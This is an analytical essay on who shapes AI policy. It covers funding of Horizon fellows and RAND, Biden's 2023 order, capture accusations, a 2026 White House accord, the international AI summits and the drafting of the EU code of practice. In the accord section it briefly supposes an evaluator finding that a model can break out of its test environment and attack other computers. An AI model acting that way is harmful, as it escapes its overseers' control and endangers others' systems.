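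The conflict-of-interest rules for such arrangements mostly concern money. Experts on loan to a federal agency may not work on matters in which they or the employer paying them have a financial stake. A Senate office has to report who pays its fellows, and the fellows have to accept the Senate's code of conduct. Under House guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit their sponsor. Horizon sells nothing and says it takes no policy positions, so its fellows could easily satisfy all of these rules. None of them covers a donor to the sponsor who wants a policy because he believes in it. Horizon itself refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes, but that rule is awkward to apply to a founding donor whose policy interests were the reason for the programme.

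### What Politico documented and what it implied

Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 13 October 2023) that Horizon had fellows in some of the offices that mattered most to AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for his AI plans, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies need a licence to build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees that deal with AI. At least two attended a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press.

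The article also described Open Philanthropy's ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and the organization's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy did not dispute that these ties existed but disagreed with the article about what they meant.

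Most of this was already public. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, and Open Philanthropy published its grants. The main exception was an email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank and a former Biden White House official. In April 2023 he sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not yet final. But privately giving even an unfinished plan to people who help write laws looks much more like the closed-door lobbying that critics fear than running a fellowship with a public list of names.

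The network's critics in the article drew three conclusions from these facts, but the evidence for those conclusions is thinner. One was that the fellows were steering Congress towards extinction risk. Bordelon did not trace any clause of a bill to a fellow. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law to support semiconductor manufacturing and research. Offices have a reason to play down such help, however. The placement in Blumenthal's office deserved the most scrutiny, but his spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, and the public still doesn't know.

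Critics also concluded that the donors stood to profit. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, with the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, called the idea that it acted for financial gain misguided. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The transfer makes personal greed an unlikely motive, but a conflict remains because the charity can give away more when Anthropic does well.

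AI researchers such as Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on future catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, expected Congress to act on AI only once before losing interest. That fear was reasonable in 2023, but it has not come true in legislation. Congress passed no law on extinction risk, and its best-known AI law of the next two years, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, deals with sexual deepfakes.

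Horizon's replies also have weak points. Zwetsloot said that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, did not screen for belief in long-term risks and included people who disagreed about them. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placement, even in the first year. But Bordelon found a Google document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also asked for "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Both statements can be true if the organisers chose people who were interested in catastrophic risks without requiring them to reach particular conclusions. But a group chosen that way will bring up those risks more often than a random group of AI experts.

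Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Later filings suggest it was large. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give, donated $11.8 million to Horizon in 2023. That is more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The next year's filings, collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, show $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which can pass on a donor's money without naming the donor. Horizon may have good reasons to accept such gifts, but because of them the filings don't show whether it had become less dependent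 on Moskovitz.

In Bordelon's article, David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the more modest demand for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation, at arm's length from a pro-Israel lobby, that paid for foreign policy experts in Congress. Full disclosure would have been a small burden for Horizon, which could have answered the question about its funding with a percentage.

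Other outlets soon made the story cruder. In the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly", a word Bordelon had not used. TYT (2023), an online news programme, said nobody could know how much more Open Philanthropy had spent, because Horizon was a nonprofit. But American nonprofits and foundations have to file tax returns that anyone can read, which is how the $11.8 million became public.

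Fellows still found work in government after the publicity. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reported that the institute had placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who had finished a fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which advertised the programme in July 2026, listed the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) among the places where fellows had worked. Officials who need technical help apparently care less about its source than journalists and rival advocates do.

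### The executive order of October 2023

Seventeen days after Politico's article appeared, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. For the AI safety field, its most important section used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report the training to the Commerce Department, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing. The order was hardly a victory for one camp, since other sections dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

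RAND's part in it became a second scandal. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and had close ties to effective altruism. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed both the coming order and new controls on chip exports. Politico reported on this in December, relying on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to Best of AI's summary, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*. The researcher argued that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the phrase.

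A spokesperson for RAND answered that RAND's job was to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny and accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially its safety section. He added that RAND's spokesperson had admitted that RAND made initial recommendations for some provisions.

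These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A think tank can propose a reporting rule that the White House adopts and still truthfully say that its chief executive did not write the order. Bordelon himself told Politico's DFD newsletter, in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), that it was not necessarily uncommon for people like Matheny and Alstott to move straight from the White House to a think tank. He had also heard RAND employees on the recording voicing concern about the organisation's AI work, so some of the unease came from inside RAND.

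Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in April and May 2023, $10 million of it for biosecurity. In October it gave another $10.5 million, which its grant record, *RAND Corporation*, describes as money to spend at Matheny's discretion. RAND says it has strict rules that stop funders from influencing its conclusions. Such rules can stop a donor from changing a report, but not from finding a researcher who already agrees with the donor and paying for more of that person's work. Matheny had worried about catastrophic risks for years before these grants, so they didn't need to change his opinion, but they gave him more staff to pursue it than people with other opinions had.

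President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised repeal, which required only the president's signature. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the companies' reports routine, but had not finished it.

The revocation is weaker evidence than it first appears that insider gains are fragile without public backing. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, including one on lowering prescription drug prices, a widely popular cause. Any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, however many people like it. Public support could have protected the reporting rules only by persuading Congress to write them into law, which neither the fellows nor anyone else managed to do.

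Some of what insiders won also survived. The government's AI Safety Institute, founded in the same week as the order, still exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though with less talk of safety. The US kept restricting chip exports to China but loosened some of the limits. Both were useful to the new administration, the institute for its expertise about foreign AI and the export limits for the advantage they gave over a rival. The reporting rules mainly imposed duties on American companies, and few people with influence in the new White House wanted to keep them.

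### Is talk of extinction marketing?

Critics of the order also argued that companies had a commercial reason to accept rules. In October 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of massive corporate lobbying. In Bordelon's article, Venkatasubramanian summed up the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

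This mixes several accusations that need different evidence. If talk of doom is marketing, companies gain from it even without new rules, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive. If it is a bid for regulatory capture, they should be asking for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. If it is a scam, the people giving the warnings must not believe them. The scam charge fits the nonprofits badly, since many of their founders were warning about AI long before anyone had a product to sell. It is harder to rule out for a chief executive who gives the same warning while raising billions of dollars to build the technology, though that executive could be sincere and still benefit from being believed.

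Capture is the most serious of the three. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to require licences for advanced AI, and Raji told Bordelon that only a few firms would be able to comply. For example, a licence that cost $2 million a year to obtain and keep would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million.

Levine replied that the rules would apply only to frontier models, which start-ups don't build, so they would affect only OpenAI and Anthropic. That argument holds as long as the threshold stays above what small companies can afford, as the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations did in 2023. But computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller companies too. Whether a rule like this protects incumbents depends on details such as who can change the threshold, which critics on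 both sides rarely discussed.

The two companies closest to Open Philanthropy also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". If there had been a coordinated effort to secure licences for the benefit of both companies, they would presumably have taken the same position.

### The accusation moves to the right

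In 2023 most critics of the safety insiders were academics and civil rights advocates, who thought the insiders were serving the AI companies' interests. By 2025 the loudest criticism came from conservatives and investors, who thought the same people were stifling the industry.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on social media of "sophisticated regulatory capture" based on fear. He was reacting to an essay in which Clark described both hope and fear about AI, and he blamed the company for a rush of state AI laws that he said hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the California law his company had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption addresses the complaint about start-ups, but not the narrower charge that a company already running expensive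 safety tests gains when the law requires its large rivals to run them too. Someone who sincerely wanted every company to run the tests would support the same law, so supporting it doesn't reveal a company's motive. In the same month several nonprofits revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, which meant the field now faced suspicion from an AI company as well.

The Washington Examiner reported on Horizon at about this time. It asked the office of Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, whether the fellow had helped with the GAIN AI Act, a bill Banks had introduced to give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying advanced chips. His office did not respond. According to two profiles on Horizon's website, one fellow had supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department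 bureau that administers them. Both then received offers to stay in government. The profiles are better evidence that fellows work on policies close to the donors' interests than anything in the Politico article. They don't show that the fellows changed the outcome, and Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's final defence bill.

Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows span the political spectrum and that their hosts decide what they work on. The placements support the first claim, since nine fellows had gone to Republican offices in Congress and six to Democratic ones. Stretton's remark about the AI industry inserting its staff, by then two years old, also reappeared in an article about restrictions that the biggest maker of AI chips opposed.

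The largest figures come from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in 2026 by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project. It describes a "machine" of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic that has given $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. It also reports more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of which went to Democrats.

The sums add up correctly to $43.7 billion, but about 86% of that has not been given yet. Much of it depends on pledges by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their wealth, and therefore on what their shares sell for. The founders have not promised to spend the money on AI policy. The other $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient, which funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare as well as AI work, so counting all of those grants as AI lobby money makes the lobby look richer than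 it is.

The political total needs similar care. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million of it, or 22%. The report also counts donors such as the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who gives to Democrats for many reasons and is no ally of those who want to slow AI down, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who said after his company collapsed that he had secretly given Republicans about as much as Democrats. If he was telling the truth, the 99.8% figure covers only disclosed donations.

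The group wants Congress to stop states from making their own AI rules (called preemption), and the report argues for this. Its president, Aiden Buzzetti, calls for "sunlight" on other organisations' donors but names none of his own in the summary. These interests don't make the funding figures false. Coefficient is the field's dominant funder, and its main donor does give to one party. A Republican senator would be right to want to know this before relying on a briefing from a group that Coefficient supports. The report also claims that "safety" is a cover for something else, but Buzzetti would need evidence of the donors' intentions to support that, which lists of grants don't provide.

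People have used the same facts about money to argue both that the donors serve the AI companies and that they sabotage them. Richard Ngo's argument that outsiders can't verify the field's motives predicts this quite well, because people who can't check a motive tend to assume the one they already fear.

### The sums beside industry's lobbying

Supporters of the field often answer such criticism by saying that the technology industry spends much more, but whether it does depends on which spending is counted.

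| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fellowship cohort | 2022 | $2.9 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Good Ventures to Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Washington Examiner |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND | April to October 2023 | $26 million | Bordelon; Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 2019 and 2021 | $97 million | Bordelon |
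| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2022 | nearly $69 million | Lazzaro |

The five companies spent about 24 times as much on lobbying in 2022 as the first fellowship cohort cost. But the grants to RAND and Horizon in 2023 came to $37.8 million, more than half of the companies' 2022 lobbying total. The companies were also lobbying about taxes, competition law and much else. OpenAI, the company that critics mentioned most often, reported only about $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024.

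Neither side's total is exact. Companies don't have to count their grants to think tanks as lobbying, and much of what RAND and the Georgetown centre do with their grants is ordinary research that no congressional office ever reads. Still, the safety field seems to have been one of the best-funded voices in Washington on catastrophic AI risk in 2023. Describing it then as a small group of outsiders facing a giant industry was misleading, although the super PACs of the 2026 elections have since changed the balance.

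### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a much simpler arrangement than Biden's order three years earlier. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amodei signed even though Trump had barred Anthropic from federal agencies and, according to the Bull Moose Project, called its leaders "Leftwing nut jobs".

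Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

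The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord's text states that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

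The promise of outside evaluation is a gain on paper, and in one respect it goes beyond Biden's order, which made companies report their own tests but did not make them bring in an auditor. But if an evaluator finds that a new model can break out of its test environment and attack other computers, under the accord the evaluator tells the company's board committee, which is supposed to have the problem fixed. The four layers do not require the company to tell the government or the public, or to delay the release. Under the 2023 order, a company above the threshold would have had to report its test results to the Commerce Department.

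The accord also sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company finds its own auditor, so it could choose one that is easy to please, and outsiders would have no way to compare the results.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A regulator might try to enforce it indirectly by arguing that a company that advertised these audits and then skipped them had deceived its customers. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing. No legislator, union, consumer group or safety nonprofit signed either. The text gives such groups no part in choosing auditors or writing the standards, and no right to see an audit. Zuckerberg said the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology. They may reassure people who already trust Meta, but they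 offer no new information to anyone who doesn't.

Insiders produced the accord, and like the 2023 order, it depends on one president. Another president could ignore it without having to revoke it, and its signatories could drop it too.

The administration has since planned a small role for groups outside the AI industry. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's client briefing. The force is to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

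## Civil society at the AI summits and in the EU code of practice

President Trump's plan for his Super Intelligence Force to work with public interest groups does not settle how much influence those groups will have. Officials consult a group when they ask for its views, even if they then ignore them. They have heard the group if its views change the decision, or if they at least explain why not. The group has power to decide only if it can vote on the decision or block it. At three international AI summits and in the drafting of a European code for AI companies, organisers consulted civil society widely but gave it almost no power to decide.

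### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, mainly to discuss frontier AI. Matt Clifford, one of its organisers, announced about 100 places for ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. He said places were limited because the venue was small and the government wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

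The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 organisations under "academia and civil society". UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 from industry, half of them based in the United States. The academic and civil society group is larger, but at least 17 of its members are universities or parts of universities, and none is a trade union. About eight work on AI safety or fund it, including the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy.

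Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that it was a "missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) coordinated the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter, which called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'". The signatories added that the companies building the risky systems were now trying to shape the rules. They wanted ministers to attend to people who had been fired by an algorithm or refused a loan because of their postcode.

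Exclusion was only part of the signatories' complaint, since the AI Now Institute signed the letter and was also on the guest list, as was Mozilla's foundation. The letter called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", which fits the list better than "absent" would. The list and the programme were public, and the signatories mostly objected to who was invited, what the agenda covered and how much influence the companies had, so publishing more papers would not have satisfied them. The letter also presented extinction risk as the companies' subject, so the safety field's main concern suffered by association.

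The government could say that it heard from far more people than it could seat at the summit, but those people had little chance of changing the agenda. Its summary of the preparations, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes 24 events with partners such as the Royal Society and the trade body techUK. Ministers attended most of them. Participants talked about jobs, bias, disinformation and the power of large companies. The government responded to some of these concerns by promising that its new AI Safety Institute would look into bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks. But it had set the summit's five objectives before it gathered these views, and it published the summary the day before the summit began.

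The technology commentator Stephanie Hare argued in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* that such events could not replace having unions, civil liberties groups and children's organisations at the summit itself. She pointed out that the US Senate's first AI forum had included people from similar groups. That forum was closed to the press, so a private meeting can have a broader guest list than a well-publicised one.

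Broad participation is partly a matter of fairness, but it can also improve safety work. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the design researcher Ewa Luger argued in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* that technical experts had made cars more dangerous for women by designing seatbelts and crash-test dummies around an average man. Pulse oximeters measured blood oxygen less accurately on darker skin, and hospitals missed dangerously low levels during the COVID pandemic. These cases are a good reason to involve the people who will live with a system, but a weaker reason to have them lead the assessment of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, where specialised knowledge matters more.

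Connected by Data also recruited a People's Panel on AI, made up of about a dozen members of the public who did not represent any organisation. It chose them through a lottery designed to produce a mixed group. Over four days they attended talks at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the summit, and discussed them with professional facilitators. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) reports that the panel members were glad to hear about jobs, education, elections and the creative industries. They also welcomed the summit declaration's attention to AI safety, so, unlike much of the open letter, they did not treat present harms and future dangers as competing concerns.

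The panel recommended giving citizens a part in governing AI, both in Britain and internationally. It also wanted more public education about AI and help for workers whose jobs would change. A dozen people are too few to represent a country statistically, but after four days of listening and argument, their opinions were better informed than those a poll would have found. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond to it. There is no public sign that any British government has since given citizens the standing role that the panel wanted.

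The summit produced a declaration by 28 countries and the EU. The UK government also commissioned a report on the state of AI science, led by Yoshua Bengio with an advisory panel from the participating countries. People working on AI safety had wanted this kind of official attention for years, and they got it from a meeting that unions considered closed to them.

### Larger summits in Paris and New Delhi

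Later summit hosts admitted many more people. The attendance figures below come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), and *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how civil society took part.

| Summit | Participants | Civil society's access | Endorsements of the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
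| Bletchley, November 2023 | about 100 | Selected invitations | 28 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | over 1,000 | Steering committee and working groups, restricted access to the main summit | 58 countries |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000 recorded | Open to the public, but closed to civil society on the day of the prime minister's speech | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91 |

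Before the Paris summit, more than 40 experts and civil society figures used Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025) to ask for a more meaningful part in governing AI. Amnesty International (2025) urged governments not to let corporate interests outweigh the people whom AI already harms. After the summit, Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that civil society groups had found it extremely hard to get in. He reported that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day, that they met behind closed doors on the second, and that only governments contributed to the final statement.

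The statement opens by listing civil society representatives among those who gathered in Paris (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They did attend, but a reader could easily assume that they had also helped to write the statement. The United States and Britain refused to sign it (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). Broader attendance had not produced broader agreement among governments, and without the United States, home to most frontier companies, the statement could do little to restrain those companies.

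India's summit was arguably the most open to civil society. The Indian government set up working groups, accredited events organised by outsiders and put civil society sessions in the main programme. One of the accredited events brought together more than 400 people from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups. But Hickok and colleagues, who helped to run that event, found that little of the discussion reached decision-makers. They describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but exclude it from setting the agenda.

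The clearest example is the closed day, when heads of state and technology executives attended the prime minister's speech but civil society could not. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* also alleges that organisers brought in students to raise the numbers. The attendance figure of 600,000 is therefore a poor measure of participation, especially since visitors can attend by walking through an exhibition hall without being asked for their opinions.

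The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, which its drafters called "chakras", and its principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*). It had 88 endorsements according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and 91 according to a later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Hickok and colleagues welcomed its attention to poorer countries' access to AI but found nothing adequate on human rights and no way to track whether governments keep their promises.

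Attention to severe risks declined between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while attendance grew. Alanoca and Okolo describe a shift from safety and governance towards innovation and national AI champions, which governments and companies wanted. Rights groups and unions had too little influence over the summit texts to have caused this shift, and they lost ground as well. The timing therefore does not show that broad coalitions dilute the safety agenda.

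### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test than the summits, because participants worked on a text that companies would actually use. The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The code is voluntary and tells companies how they can show that they comply. The drafting went as follows:

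1. In July 2024 the European Commission's AI Office invited organisations and experts to apply. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that it approved nearly 400 organisations. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, count nearly 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia.

2. The participants met as a plenary on 30 September and joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with finding risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside companies.

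3. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the drafts. After each draft, participants could send comments and speak at meetings. They received the third draft on 11 March 2025, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave them until 30 March to answer a survey about it.

4. The chairs also held separate workshops with companies that make general-purpose models.

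5. The chairs delivered the final text on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, approved it in August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

Nobody in the plenary could vote on the text. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) contains the European Commission's promise to finish the code on the basis of participants' feedback, but the chairs decided which feedback to accept. A small charity had 19 days to read a long technical document, agree on a position and reply, while a large company could give that work to a legal department and then argue its case in a workshop.

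Those workshops caused the most anger. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, investigated the drafting with the German group LobbyControl. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The European Writers' Council, a participant, shared this concern (*EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures*, 2025). In June, as the drafting neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati said the Commission was giving a few leading American firms privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory also joined a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that consultancies helping the Commission with the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

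The Commission had announced the workshops at the outset, explaining that the code was mainly written for model providers and promising to share minutes with everyone in the plenary. The providers' position is a reasonable argument for asking them whether a test is feasible, but a less convincing one for hearing their objections without other participants present, since a rights group that reads the minutes afterwards cannot challenge a company's claim while the chairs are considering it. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some other participants praised the process as inclusive, though they thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

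### Discrimination, from draft to draft

The treatment of discrimination may show how much this access achieved. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", meaning dangers that could spread widely through society. In the first draft of the code, in November 2024, the chairs included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every such company would have to assess, and they kept it in the second draft a month later.

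In a confidential paper about the second draft, Meta complained of "regulatory overreach". The third draft, in March, shortened the compulsory list of risks to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The chairs moved discrimination to a separate, optional list. Civil society groups objected, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the code was making the protection of fundamental rights voluntary.

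The final text was a compromise. The same four dangers remained compulsory for all companies, which also had to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying other systemic risks from their models. However, discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

The chairs moved the provision both times, and the published drafts do not prove whose arguments persuaded them. Companies had asked for a narrower code, but the chairs may also have decided for themselves that discrimination depends more on how people use a model than on how powerful it is. The provision's partial return followed protests by elected legislators as well as campaigners, so civil society groups can't claim sole credit for it.

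The AI safety field did much better than the rights groups. Loss of control, the field's main concern, stayed on the compulsory list from the first draft to the last. Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired the working group on technical ways of reducing risk. People who shared the field's concerns therefore helped write the text, while other civil society groups commented on it. The companies did not get everything they wanted either. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

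### Counting meetings in Brussels

Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google, while 12 were with civil society and one was with academics. Campaigners often say, correctly on these figures, that industry had seven times as many meetings as civil society.

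The report came out in November, so the figure does not cover the whole year. It also leaves out junior officials, who do much of the drafting, and informal advice, such as the advice CeSIA gives officials in Paris. But a separate count for the European Parliament gave a similar result. Of the 277 meetings on AI that its members had registered by mid-October, 185 were with industry and about one in ten were with civil society, a ratio of more than six to one.

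Newer counts cover meetings on all subjects, so they can't show whether the ratio for AI has changed. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* found in April 2025 that 16% of the new Commission's meetings were with civil society. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Antwerp Counter Declaration* (2026) gives the same share for meetings held by commissioners' personal staff, against 40% for companies and 29% for business associations, or a little over four business meetings for each one with an NGO. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies declared 146 Commission meetings in the first half of 2025, but gives no matching figure for civil society. It also reports 890 full-time technology lobbyists in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023.

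Meetings are only a rough guide to influence, partly because companies also have the staff to prepare for them. During the final negotiations on the AI Act, Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' own four-column format, with Meta's wording in the column reserved for the agreed text. Few charities could produce a document like that, which officials could copy from.

In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on duties for all foundation models, the large models on which many AI products run, and stricter duties for the most powerful ones. Industry's seven-to-one advantage in meetings had not been enough to prevent this. Corporate Europe Observatory had been too quick to write, a month earlier, that companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping out requirements for these models.

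### The delay of 2026

Companies then tried to postpone the act. When the code came out in July 2025, the Commission said it would not delay enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But in November it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The delay would apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, scoring people for credit and helping the police. The Commission argued that companies could not comply yet because the technical standards they needed were not ready.

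More than 120 civil society groups and unions had already opposed the package as a retreat from rights that the EU had recently granted. They objected to the delay and to a plan to let companies stop registering a system in a public database if the companies themselves judged that it was not high-risk. Without registration, campaigners could not easily find such a system and question the company's judgement.

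Civil society groups did not stop the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates for those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The groups had more success with the details. In March 2026, member states' governments put the registration duty back into their negotiating position. The EU's data protection authorities had also asked for this, and their advice may have counted for more than the groups' campaign.

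The final law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Legislators took up the ban after public outrage in January over sexualised pictures of women and children that people had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Women's groups and child protection charities had asked for action on such images for years, and the scandal brought the issue the attention it had lacked.

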